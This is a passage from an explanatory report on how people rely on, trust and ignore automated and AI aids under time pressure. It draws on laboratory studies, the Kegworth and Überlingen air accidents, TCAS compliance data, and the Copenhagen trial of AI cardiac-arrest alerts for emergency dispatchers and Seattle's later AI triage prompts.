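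This supports the prediction that hurried people rely on machines more, but the new orders, which changed people's priorities, could also explain it. Unlike the calm version, they gave people a reason to make a second plan, so people might have called the automation again even with five minutes to respond. To separate the effects of the deadline and the new orders, the researchers would have needed a version with the same orders and plenty of time.

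Time pressure made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. The researchers also found no change in the order in which people browsed, compared and matched missiles. Luchins had studied people who stick to a learned method, but these results do not show a general return to one.

The participants' own accounts were more varied. The researchers questioned them afterwards while replaying a recording of their screen, so the following are debriefing remarks rather than measured effects:

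- Some had refused to use the automation because they did not know the algorithm and had heard that its plans were not the best possible. They usually thought they could do better by hand, and most did not think it worth the effort to get to know the automation.
- Several said they realised afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.
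- An experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, trusted the automation and considered its plans good enough.
- The person who did best under time pressure also said that he trusted the algorithm. After the new orders arrived, he called the automation, changed the assignment of a pair of missiles and beat everyone else.

The people who refused the automation did what planners fear, but their reasons had little to do with stress and would have applied equally in the calm version of the task. The people who said they were too pressed to think of it come closer to reversion, because they apparently would have used it if they had been calmer. Their remarks resemble relapse errors, in which people under a deadline fail to carry out a better choice. However, they gave this explanation after learning how the task had gone, and may have found pressure an easier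 explanation than not having thought of the automation.

An average increase in use can hide differences between people, since some may call the automation at once while others forget that it exists. The participants did better in whichever version came second, so they were probably still learning the software. Trained officers who knew it well might have behaved differently.

### More recent work with AI tools

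Programmers who already use AI seem to give it more of their work when time is short. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each developer's work as a series of steps, then had an AI model estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved. If a job would take 100 steps without AI and takes 55 with it, the score is 0.45.

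The average reliance score was 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in about 26 percent of their interactions, compared with 12 percent for those with four hours, and rejected it less often. But Padmakumar and colleagues were testing the score, not the effect of time pressure. They assumed from earlier research that hurry increases reliance, and took the difference as a sign that the score worked. Simpler measures, such as the number of interactions with the AI, did not differ clearly between the groups.

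People do not always consult an AI assistant when one is available. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them ask a chatbot. In the first experiment, which had no time pressure, people with access consulted it on only a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with time pressure, people still tended to adopt the chatbot's answers uncritically. Consulting a tool and believing it are separate decisions, and time pressure could make people less likely to consult it but more likely to believe it when they do.

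### What seems to decide the direction

Whether the aid is already on the screen or has to be called up probably matters, since time pressure apparently kept some of the missile planners from calling it. But the planners as a group called the automation more under pressure, and the developers handed over more work. A tool that takes one click to call and saves several minutes can be attractive to someone in a hurry. No experiment described here tested the same aid both ways, so the evidence for this difference comes from comparing very different tasks.

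The effect of time pressure also depends on how long the advice takes to check. In the alien puzzles, accepting the AI's answer saved people from working through the rules to confirm that a medicine was the best one. Under time pressure, those who saw the answer at the start worked faster and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Time pressure gives people less reason to rely on advice when they can judge for themselves almost as quickly as they can read it, as with an easy target.

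Practice can increase or decrease reliance on an automated aid, depending on what people have practised. The developers regularly used AI tools and the Air Force officer was used to planning with a computer, so for them, as for a pilot who always flies on autopilot, using a machine was the practised method. The pathology professionals had practised the task itself, and those with more years of experience relied on the AI less. Time pressure is least likely to increase use of an aid when someone has a lot of practice at the task and very little with the aid, such as a veteran commander with a new planning tool.

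The conditions in which people practise may also have lasting effects. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it ended. An emergency service that always trains its staff under time pressure might teach them to accept an aid's advice without checking it, even when they have time to.

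## How trust in an aid is learned and lost

The missile planners who refused the automation had almost no experience with it and relied largely on what they had heard. Emergency staff probably also judge a new AI aid at first by what trainers and colleagues tell them, then revise that judgment as they watch it succeed or fail. If they don't use it in a flood because it failed on ordinary shifts, the cause is learned distrust, though an emergency planner might blame stress.

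### Trust and self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, which sometimes developed faults. They also rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. People tended to leave the automation on when they trusted it more than themselves and to switch to manual control when the reverse was true, so trust alone did not explain their choices.

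A person may stop using an aid that they trust as much as ever because they have become more confident working without it. Self-confidence also affects how people react to mistakes. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a car navigation aid made errors. Drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in the aid and cut their reliance on it more than drivers in an unfamiliar one. A fire crew in its own district might similarly give up on a routing aid after a mistake that a crew from another county would overlook.

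Self-confidence can be misplaced, too. Lee and See describe another experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

As in the experiments on time pressure, reliance seems to depend on whether people's experience is with automation or with the task. In one laboratory task, pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did. But in Sanchez's simulator, people who had driven farm vehicles relied on the collision alarm less than people who had not.

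### What people base their trust on

Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in an aid: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers made it for). Suppose a flood officer is deciding whether to trust a program that maps where water will go. The officer may have seen that its maps were right last winter (performance), or know that it combines river levels with the height of the land (process). The officer may also know that its designers built it for river floods, not burst water mains (purpose).

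Trust that rests on only one of these bases is fragile. An officer who knows only the program's good record cannot tell whether a bad map is a rare accident or a sign that the program does not suit this kind of flood. If the officer also knows that the program is meant for river floods, they can see that a bad map of flooding from a burst water main is no reason to stop using it for rivers.

People who have only read a description of an automated system may start with faith in it, because they know its purpose before they have seen it work. The robot in the smoky corridor, which was labelled with its purpose, is probably an example. Psychologists once expected trust in machines to develop in the opposite order, as it often does between people, starting with observed performance and ending in something like faith.

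### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's reliability. If an aid is right 80 percent of the time and a dispatcher expects that, the dispatcher's trust is well calibrated. Expecting 95 percent would be overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and expecting 50 percent would be distrust, which can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of reliability. Suppose a control room has one aid that is right 95 percent of the time and another that is right 60 percent. A dispatcher who estimates their reliability at 80 and 75 percent has noticed which is better but has poor resolution, because a large difference in reliability has produced only a small difference in trust.

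Specificity is how much trust varies with the part of an aid in use and the conditions at the time. A call-taker's trust has high functional specificity if they trust a program's transcripts of English calls but not its translations from Polish. It has high temporal specificity if they trust the program less on a night when the phone lines are bad. Functional specificity was fairly high in the pasteurisation plant, where a fault in one controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

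Temporal specificity matters most for emergencies. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time on ordinary days and 60 percent in storms, and one day in ten is stormy. Over the year it is right 91.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60). Someone who always expects 91.5 percent is calibrated on average but trusts the aid far too much in a storm, when mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

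### How trust falls and recovers

Trust does not jump straight to a new level when an aid starts to fail. Lee and Moray found that a fault had its largest effect at once and smaller effects afterwards. A simplified version of their model has trust close a fixed share of the gap between its present level and the aid's performance in each period:

*new trust = old trust + k × (performance − old trust)*

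Suppose *k* is 0.3, trust and performance both start at 80 out of 100, and a fault cuts performance to 40. Over the next three periods, trust falls to 68, about 60 and about 54. If an engineer then repairs the aid, trust climbs to about 62, 67 and 71 over the following three periods. The person therefore trusts the aid too much for a while after the fault and too little for a while after the repair.

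The recovery in this example assumes that the person keeps watching the aid. In the experiments, trust did not fully recover when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this may be because people who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation worked. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow, because an operator who leaves the automation on sees it succeed and trusts it more, while one with slightly less trust turns it off and learns nothing more about it.

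People can regain trust in some aids more easily than in others. A dispatcher who ignores cardiac arrest alerts still sees them and can notice if they are usually right, but a flood officer who has stopped opening a mapping program gets no such evidence.

The timing of failures also matters, but the findings conflict. Lee and See cite research in which people trusted and relied on an aid less if it started out unreliable, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability began high and then fell. Sanchez, however, found that recent errors lowered trust and estimates of reliability more than earlier ones did. Perhaps early failures do lasting damage mainly when they lead people to stop using an aid. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students had to keep using an aid after it made an early wrong diagnosis, and their trust began to recover.

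People react to what a failure seems to reveal about an aid, as well as to the size of the failure. In the research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error, which people could learn to allow for. People who expected an aid to be perfect sometimes stopped using it when they found it was not.

Errors on easy cases are particularly damaging to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that people lost trust in an aid that missed targets they could easily spot themselves. A trainee who cannot read a street sign probably cannot navigate, but software may fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at others. A call-taker who sees the name of the main street misspelled in a transcript may conclude that the software is useless, though it could still be good at picking out the words "not breathing".

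### False alarms and compliance

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, with people taking longer to respond to later warnings. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted this effect, so what colleagues say about an alarm can evidently matter as well as its actual record.

James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30 percent of alarms are true and a person responds to 30 percent of alarms at random, they will miss 70 percent of the real events and make the right choice only 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). They would be right 70 percent of the time if they ignored every alarm.

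At this rate, ignoring ten alarms means missing three real events, while responding to all ten means seven wasted responses. Responding to every alarm is better than ignoring them all if a missed event does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wasted response. Otherwise, ignoring them all is better. A missed cardiac arrest does far more harm than that. But cardiac arrest is rare among emergency calls, so even an accurate aid can raise many more false alerts than true ones.

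Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in 2007 that when an aid was prone to false alarms, people complied less with its alerts and also relied on it less while it was silent. An aid that missed events affected only reliance. Compliance and reliance are therefore less separate in practice than Meyer's definitions might suggest.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people like taking advice from software. In one set, from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a person, such as how well applicants would do in a business school. People who had seen the model forecast and make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion.

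In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make an estimate, such as the weight of a man in a photograph, and then revise it after seeing some advice. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice when the researchers told them it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's generally had not. In Lee and See's terms, Logg's participants relied mostly on an idea of what algorithms are good at, while Dietvorst's had evidence of the algorithm's performance and weighed its errors heavily. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its answer and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave the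 algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

New staff might therefore accept an AI aid readily at first and turn against it after an obvious mistake, while experienced staff might be more sceptical from the start.

Recent work on AI suggests that trust is still easier to lose than to gain. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a semester's courses with a human adviser. Some advisers at first missed that a course was not allowed. In some versions an AI assistant caught the mistake, either when the adviser asked it to check or while it was monitoring the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

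People who had seen the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. But seeing the AI correct the mistake did not make them trust the AI more. Because participants received the advice but did not use the AI themselves, the result may apply better to a commander who gets information from a control room than to the dispatcher who works with the software. According to Kim and colleagues, 2025 research by Han and Ko also found that trust in AI advice fell sharply after obvious errors, and that later corrections could only partly restore it.

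### Kegworth: a gauge that the captain had learned to ignore

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London on its way to Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelt burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The damaged engine lost power as they approached East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people aboard, 47 died.

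The cockpit had a vibration gauge for each engine. The left one rose to its maximum within about two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it. The captain told investigators that he rarely looked at these gauges because he believed they were unreliable and gave false readings.

That belief had a good basis in older aircraft. Trimble (1990) writes in the official *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* that British regulators began to require vibration gauges in 1974. The early gauges often broke down and picked up vibration from sources other than the engines, such as bumpy runways. Airlines later removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which the captain had flown before moving to the 737. The 737-400 had a better system that filtered out vibration unrelated to the engines' rotating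 parts.

Nobody seems to have told the captain about the improvement. His 737 training did not emphasize the gauges or include simulator practice with high engine vibration. The pilots' one-day course on the differences between the 737-300 and the 737-400 also introduced a new electronic engine display, but the airline had no simulator with that display. Boeing had issued a bulletin on high vibration ten months before the crash, and Trimble thought that both pilots should have known about it. The captain had flown the 737-400 for only 23 hours.

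In Lee and See's terms, the captain's distrust was probably well calibrated to the old gauges but lacked specificity, because he applied it to vibration gauges in general. An emergency manager who gave up on a poor AI transcription tool a few years ago could make the same mistake about its replacement.

Learned distrust does not explain why the first officer missed the reading, because he had never flown a jet before joining the 737 fleet and so had no experience of the bad gauges in older jets. His training had not drawn his attention to the gauges. The display may also have made the reading easier for both pilots to miss. Its pointers were small lights, and the one that mattered was close to a more prominent number in the same colour. There was no warning light for high vibration, and Trimble concluded that the pilots would probably not have made the mistake if there had been one.

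Besides the vibration gauges, the pilots had other instruments that showed the left engine's speed fluctuating while the right engine ran steadily. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said "right". The captain ordered him to throttle back the right engine 19 seconds after the vibration began. Trimble blamed the wrong diagnosis on this haste, which went against the pilots' training to study the instruments first.

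By coincidence, the shuddering stopped as they throttled back the good engine, which seemed to prove them right. It most likely stopped because they had also just disconnected the automatic throttle, which let the damaged engine settle down. Several minutes later, the captain began to review what had happened, but a radio call interrupted him and he did not return to it.

Stress may well have contributed. Trimble thought that a severe and unfamiliar problem would have made the crew eager to settle on an explanation and reluctant to question it, but he found no sign that stress affected these pilots more than it would have affected others. He also noted that nearly all engine problems in the simulator ended with pilots shutting down an engine, so this crew did what they had practised. This resembles reversion, although there is no calm crew that faced the same engine symptoms to compare them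 with.

Haste in an unfamiliar situation best explains the first mistake. Learned distrust helps explain why the captain did not use a gauge that could have corrected it, but a lack of training more likely explains why the first officer did not. More trust in the gauges might have saved the aircraft, but looking at the other instruments for another ten seconds might have saved it too.

### Überlingen: two instructions and no clear rule

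On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. Unlike the Kegworth crew, who missed a reading, one of the crews heard an automated aid's advice, discussed it and did the opposite.

Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. It first warns pilots that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend, so it is especially dangerous for one crew to do the opposite of its instruction while the other complies.

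BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

- Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
- Seven seconds later, a Swiss air traffic controller who had noticed the conflict too late began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- With 36 seconds left, the Tupolev's pilot started to descend. In the same second, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew complied.
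- Three seconds later, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said that the other aircraft was to their right. It was to their left.
- Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot pointed this out too, but the aircraft kept descending.

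Learned distrust is not a convincing explanation. Before the alert, the crew had been using the TCAS display to locate the other aircraft, and nothing in their recorded conversation suggests that they thought the system was unreliable. They were not complacent either, because they were looking for the other aircraft.

Unfamiliarity is a more plausible explanation. The pilots had taken TCAS training between 18 and 21 months earlier, but BFU found that none of the crew had done simulator exercises that recreate a whole flight and its unexpected problems. They followed controllers' instructions on every flight. They had also begun to descend by the time TCAS issued its command to climb, so they would have had to reverse a decision in a few seconds, much like the participants in the experiments on relapse errors. Unlike those participants, however, the Tupolev crew may not have known which choice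 was right.

BFU listed the rules among the causes, calling them "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) says that US rules clearly told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, did not address such conflicts.

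Unclear rules therefore best explain the crew's choice, though time pressure made it harder to reconsider. Even a calm crew could reasonably have thought that the controller had priority. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 supports this. A trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines crews an instruction that conflicted with TCAS, and that crew also followed the controller. Albright puts the distance between the aircraft at 35 feet. The Boeing crew at Überlingen are a poor comparison because they received no instruction that conflicted with their advisory.

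In Lee and Moray's experiments, people weighed their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. The Tupolev crew had to weigh their trust in TCAS against their trust in the controller, and they may have assumed he knew more than he did. He did not know that TCAS had told them to climb. If he heard at all that the Boeing was descending, he first heard it 13 seconds before the collision.

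### What changed, and how often pilots comply now

ICAO clarified its procedures in 2003. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, pilots must now follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would put the aircraft in greater danger, for example of hitting the ground. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's reasoning that TCAS "provides only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it.

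Some advisories were also hard to understand. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus pilot who was climbing when TCAS gave the instruction "adjust vertical speed". The pilot climbed much faster, though the instruction was meant to reduce the rate of climb. A later version of the software replaced the phrase with "level off".

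Pilots often do not follow TCAS collision-avoidance advisories, even though the rule is clear. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar recordings to check how pilots responded to advisories over the busiest part of Europe. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's summary, covers nine million flight hours and reports that pilots followed only 38 percent of advisories. In 58 percent of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share who flew in the opposite direction at 34 percent.

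These figures may understate compliance because they partly reflect slow responses. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after an advisory, though pilots still failed to fly almost a third of advisories correctly. FlightGlobal reports that the researchers also had too few dangerous cases to measure the effect on safety.

We cannot tell from radar why pilots did not comply, and the researchers did not investigate this. Some pilots may have been startled, and others may have seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger. Some may have learned from experience that advisories seldom lead to a close call, as people do with false alarms. We also cannot tell whether the clearer rule helped without a comparable figure from before 2003. But the figures do suggest that unclear rules are not the only reason pilots ignore TCAS.

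*TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered the less common advisories, such as an instruction to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time. But only about 5 percent of pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training can explain few of these cases.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68 percent of test runs. But they complied for an average of 96.6 percent of each advisory's duration, so many of the failures must have been brief. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Having the aircraft respond to advisories automatically increased the share of runs with full compliance, but made compliance much worse when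 the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

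## AI alerts in emergency calls

Unlike pilots who receive a TCAS advisory, the dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial were free to ignore the software's cardiac arrest alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they had not complied with them. The trial's numbers give only limited support to the last two steps of the planners' argument, that staff will set aside a new AI aid in an emergency and that doing so causes harm, although the conclusion about compliance seems to support both.

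The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019, so the software is older than the language models behind many current tools. At the time, Blomberg and colleagues knew of no other published study of software that analysed a live emergency call and advised the dispatcher.

### How the trial worked

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers, about 70 percent of them nurses, have six weeks of training in handling calls, setting priorities and talking callers through CPR.

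The software used one program to transcribe the call and another to estimate from the transcript how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. It used only the call and asked no questions. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, it had some trouble with callers who had a dialect or an accent, or who did not speak Danish.

In 2019, the same group had published a test of the software on recorded calls. Its sensitivity, the share of cardiac arrests that it detected, was 84.1 percent, about ten percentage points higher than the dispatchers'. Its specificity, the share of other calls on which it correctly gave no alert, was 97.3 percent. The software was also faster than the dispatchers. A test on recordings couldn't show whether dispatchers would believe an alert, so the researchers went on to test the software on live calls.

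In the trial, whenever the software identified a possible cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert. All the dispatchers took part, so the same person might see an alert for one suspected arrest but not for the next. To follow an alert, a dispatcher had to send an ambulance and a physician immediately.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and later removed 4,588, leaving 654 real arrests. For 4,283 of the removed calls, the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no record of an arrest, so the alert was false. They removed the rest for reasons such as someone having started CPR before the call. Evaluators who did not know in which calls an alert had been shown then listened to the recordings and noted when the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

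| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the alert | 1.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Dispatchers recognised slightly more cardiac arrests when they saw the alert, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15), and they were no faster. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the effect on recognition could be anywhere from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 7, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

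The trial was also never likely to find the benefit its designers had in mind. Based on the 2019 study, they chose the number of calls needed to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. But dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests without an alert, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

Dispatchers did not always give CPR instructions after recognising a cardiac arrest. In the group with alerts, they recognised 296 arrests but gave instructions in only 206 calls. Some callers could not reach the patient, and some were health workers who may not have needed instructions. A better alert would not help in the remaining calls, because the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest.

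### Why most of the alerts were false

The software classified the great majority of calls correctly, but more than four in five of its alerts were false because so few calls concern a cardiac arrest. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, only 1,110 (about 0.7 percent) concerned an arrest that happened before an ambulance crew arrived.

In the trial, the AI had a sensitivity of 85.0 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent. It therefore raised about 944 true alerts (85.0 percent of 1,110 calls) and about 4,366 false ones (2.6 percent of the other 167,939 calls). The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, was 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366), or about 18 percent.

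The same calculation shows what would have made the alerts more believable:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 85.0% | 97.4% | 944 | 4,366 | 18% |
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 99.6% | 860 | 672 | 56% |
| Software that misses no arrests | 100% | 97.4% | 1,110 | 4,366 | 20% |
| Software as specific as the dispatchers | 85.0% | 99.6% | 944 | 672 | 58% |

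Even if the software had detected every cardiac arrest, it would have raised four false alerts for every true one. If its specificity had been 2.2 percentage points higher, matching the dispatchers', most of its alerts would have been true. Blomberg and colleagues therefore recommend improving specificity. The simplest way is to raise the alert threshold, but the software would then miss more arrests.

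### What heeding every alert would have cost

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have recognised another 54 cardiac arrests if they had acted on every alert. In 32 of these cases, the system had suppressed the alert, so dispatchers had nothing to act on. In the other 22, dispatchers saw an alert but still failed to recognise the arrest. These 22 were 7 percent of the arrests in the group where dispatchers were shown alerts.

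If dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would also have sent a full emergency response to 1,519 more patients whose hearts had not stopped, about 28 for each additional arrest identified. The other 2,764 false alerts would have required no extra ambulances, because dispatchers had already sent a full response to those calls, presumably for another serious problem. Overall, the service would have sent 2.7 percent more ambulances with lights and sirens.

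This could be a reasonable trade-off for finding 54 people in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers would also have acted about 20 seconds sooner on many of the arrests they did recognise. However, the researchers did not estimate how many more patients would have survived, and only about three in ten of those in the trial regained a heartbeat.

The harm from a false alert also depends on the circumstances. On a quiet morning, an ambulance sent unnecessarily is back in service within the hour. During a flood, when every ambulance is out, sending one to a false alert could leave someone else waiting. A dispatcher who ignored more alerts during the flood might therefore be making a sensible decision rather than reverting to habit.

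### Why the alerts changed so little

The alerts had little room to improve recognition, because dispatchers already recognised 90.5 percent of the cardiac arrests in the group without alerts. That was higher than their 77.5 percent across all arrests because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients. Of the roughly 250 arrests that dispatchers missed, only 54 were in the trial.

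A dispatcher also knows more than the alert does. An alert was true 18 percent of the time on average, but the dispatcher had been listening to the call as well. The group without alerts shows what the alerts would have added. Its 2,497 suppressed alerts (leaving out calls that the researchers excluded for other reasons) break down as follows:

- 2,161 were false.
- 304 concerned arrests that the dispatcher recognised anyway.
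- 32 concerned arrests that the dispatcher missed.

So only about one alert in 78 would have identified an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. When the dispatcher did not think the patient was in cardiac arrest, an alert indicating one was correct no more than about 2 percent of the time. A dispatcher who had learned this from experience would have good reason to discount the alerts, as people do with other alarms that are often false. Whether dispatchers should still have acted on the alerts depends on how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to send 28 unneeded responses.

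The best evidence that dispatchers discounted the alert is that it made little difference to how quickly they recognised an arrest. Those who saw the alert took an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, while those in the other group took 22 seconds from the moment when the suppressed alert would have appeared. Dispatchers who saw the alert seem to have reached their own conclusion at about the time they would have reached it anyway. But some had probably recognised the arrest before the alert came up. The evaluators also timed recognition, not the decision to send help. If a dispatcher sent an ambulance because of the alert and then asked more questions to make sure, the results would not show that the alert had sped up the response.

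Unfamiliarity may have contributed. The alert required no new skill, but dispatchers had few chances to learn how useful it was. The system showed 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about five a day across the whole centre. Only about two every three days concerned one of the cardiac arrests in the trial. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have taught the dispatchers more about the system.

The trial gave dispatchers another reason to work as they would without the software. The servers were too small to process more than 75 percent of calls. The software detected 85 percent of arrests on those calls, and the system then suppressed half of the alerts. A dispatcher taking a call about a cardiac arrest therefore had only about a 32 percent chance of seeing an alert (0.75 × 0.85 × 0.5), so it would have been a mistake to treat a missing alert as a sign that there was no arrest. In ordinary use,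 with larger servers and no suppressed alerts, the chance would have been about 85 percent, and dispatchers might have treated the software differently. They might also have become complacent, which the trial was not designed to detect.

Dispatchers may also have distrusted the alert. It gave no reasons, so a dispatcher who disagreed with it could not tell what the software had picked up. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that the lack of explanation, poor training and the number of false alerts could have made dispatchers hesitant. It also notes that no empirical study had investigated their reasons, and it was published in 2025, more than five years after the trial ended. The results would be the same whether dispatchers distrusted the alerts or sensibly gave them less weight. Separating these explanations would require interviews with dispatchers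 or an experiment that varied the explanations given with the alerts and the share of false alerts.

These results are not evidence that stress made dispatchers revert to familiar methods, because the trial didn't compare stressful calls with calm ones. Every call concerned a suspected cardiac arrest, and the dispatchers might have treated the alerts the same way if they had been calm.

The trial gives some evidence that ignoring the aid did harm, because at least some of the 22 patients might have got help sooner. There is weaker evidence in the trial that dispatchers ignored the aid because they were in an emergency.

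### Seattle

Michael Sayre, who co-authored the trial, is also the medical director of the Seattle Fire Department. The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019, after the company had begun listening to Seattle calls to test whether it could detect signs of cardiac arrest. According to Beekman, the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls, for example whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. The live prompts the department added in 2023 are for the nurse line, not cardiac arrest.

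This changes what happens when a dispatcher follows wrong advice. A false alert in Copenhagen led to an unnecessary ambulance journey if the dispatcher heeded it, but a wrong prompt in Seattle may leave someone who needs an ambulance waiting for one. The main worry in Copenhagen was that dispatchers would ignore good advice, whereas in Seattle it might be worse if they followed bad advice.

The prompts may also be right more often than the Copenhagen alerts, because minor problems are much more common than cardiac arrests. Suppose 20 percent of medical calls suit the nurse line and the software is as accurate as it was in Copenhagen. Out of 1,000 calls, it would correctly flag 170 and wrongly flag about 21, so 89 percent of its prompts would be right. The city has not published the real figures, but dispatchers could reasonably ignore most cardiac arrest alerts and follow most nurse-line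 prompts, even if the same company made both.

Calls to the nurse line rose by 32 percent, though Corti had at first announced a 50 percent rise. The increase does not measure what share of the prompts dispatchers followed, and something other than the prompts could have caused part of it. Sayre had hoped the prompts would even out differences in how often dispatchers used the nurse line, but he said in 2025 that they had not.

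These calls were mostly about minor problems. If dispatchers vary widely in how they use an aid on such calls, some will probably ignore it on serious ones too, for reasons unrelated to stress. But the differences could also have persisted because dispatchers who already favoured the nurse line followed more of the prompts, or because some dispatchers received more suitable calls.

### The dispute in 2026

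The department used the prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. After Beekman's report in June 2026, the city council questioned fire officials at a hearing in September. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the system. He explained that the software can put a message on the screen based on a caller's words, pace and tone, but the dispatcher still decides where to send the call.

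Giving dispatchers the final say is a safeguard only if they catch the wrong prompts. Many of the students who used Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulator also had the final say, and some followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading that contradicted it. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, so they have one less reason to follow bad advice. But the city can't tell whether the safeguard works without knowing how often the prompts are wrong and how often dispatchers follow the wrong ones.

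It would also have to know what happens to the callers. Much of the concern comes from the case of Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and who later died without receiving care. This happened in 2022, before the live prompts began, so AI did not send her there. Since that year, ambulances that the nurses order have been exempt from the city's time standards, and the city does not track how long they take. If a wrong prompt led to another wait like hers, the city might never find out. Officials told the council that the University of Washington is evaluating the program, but they gave no details.

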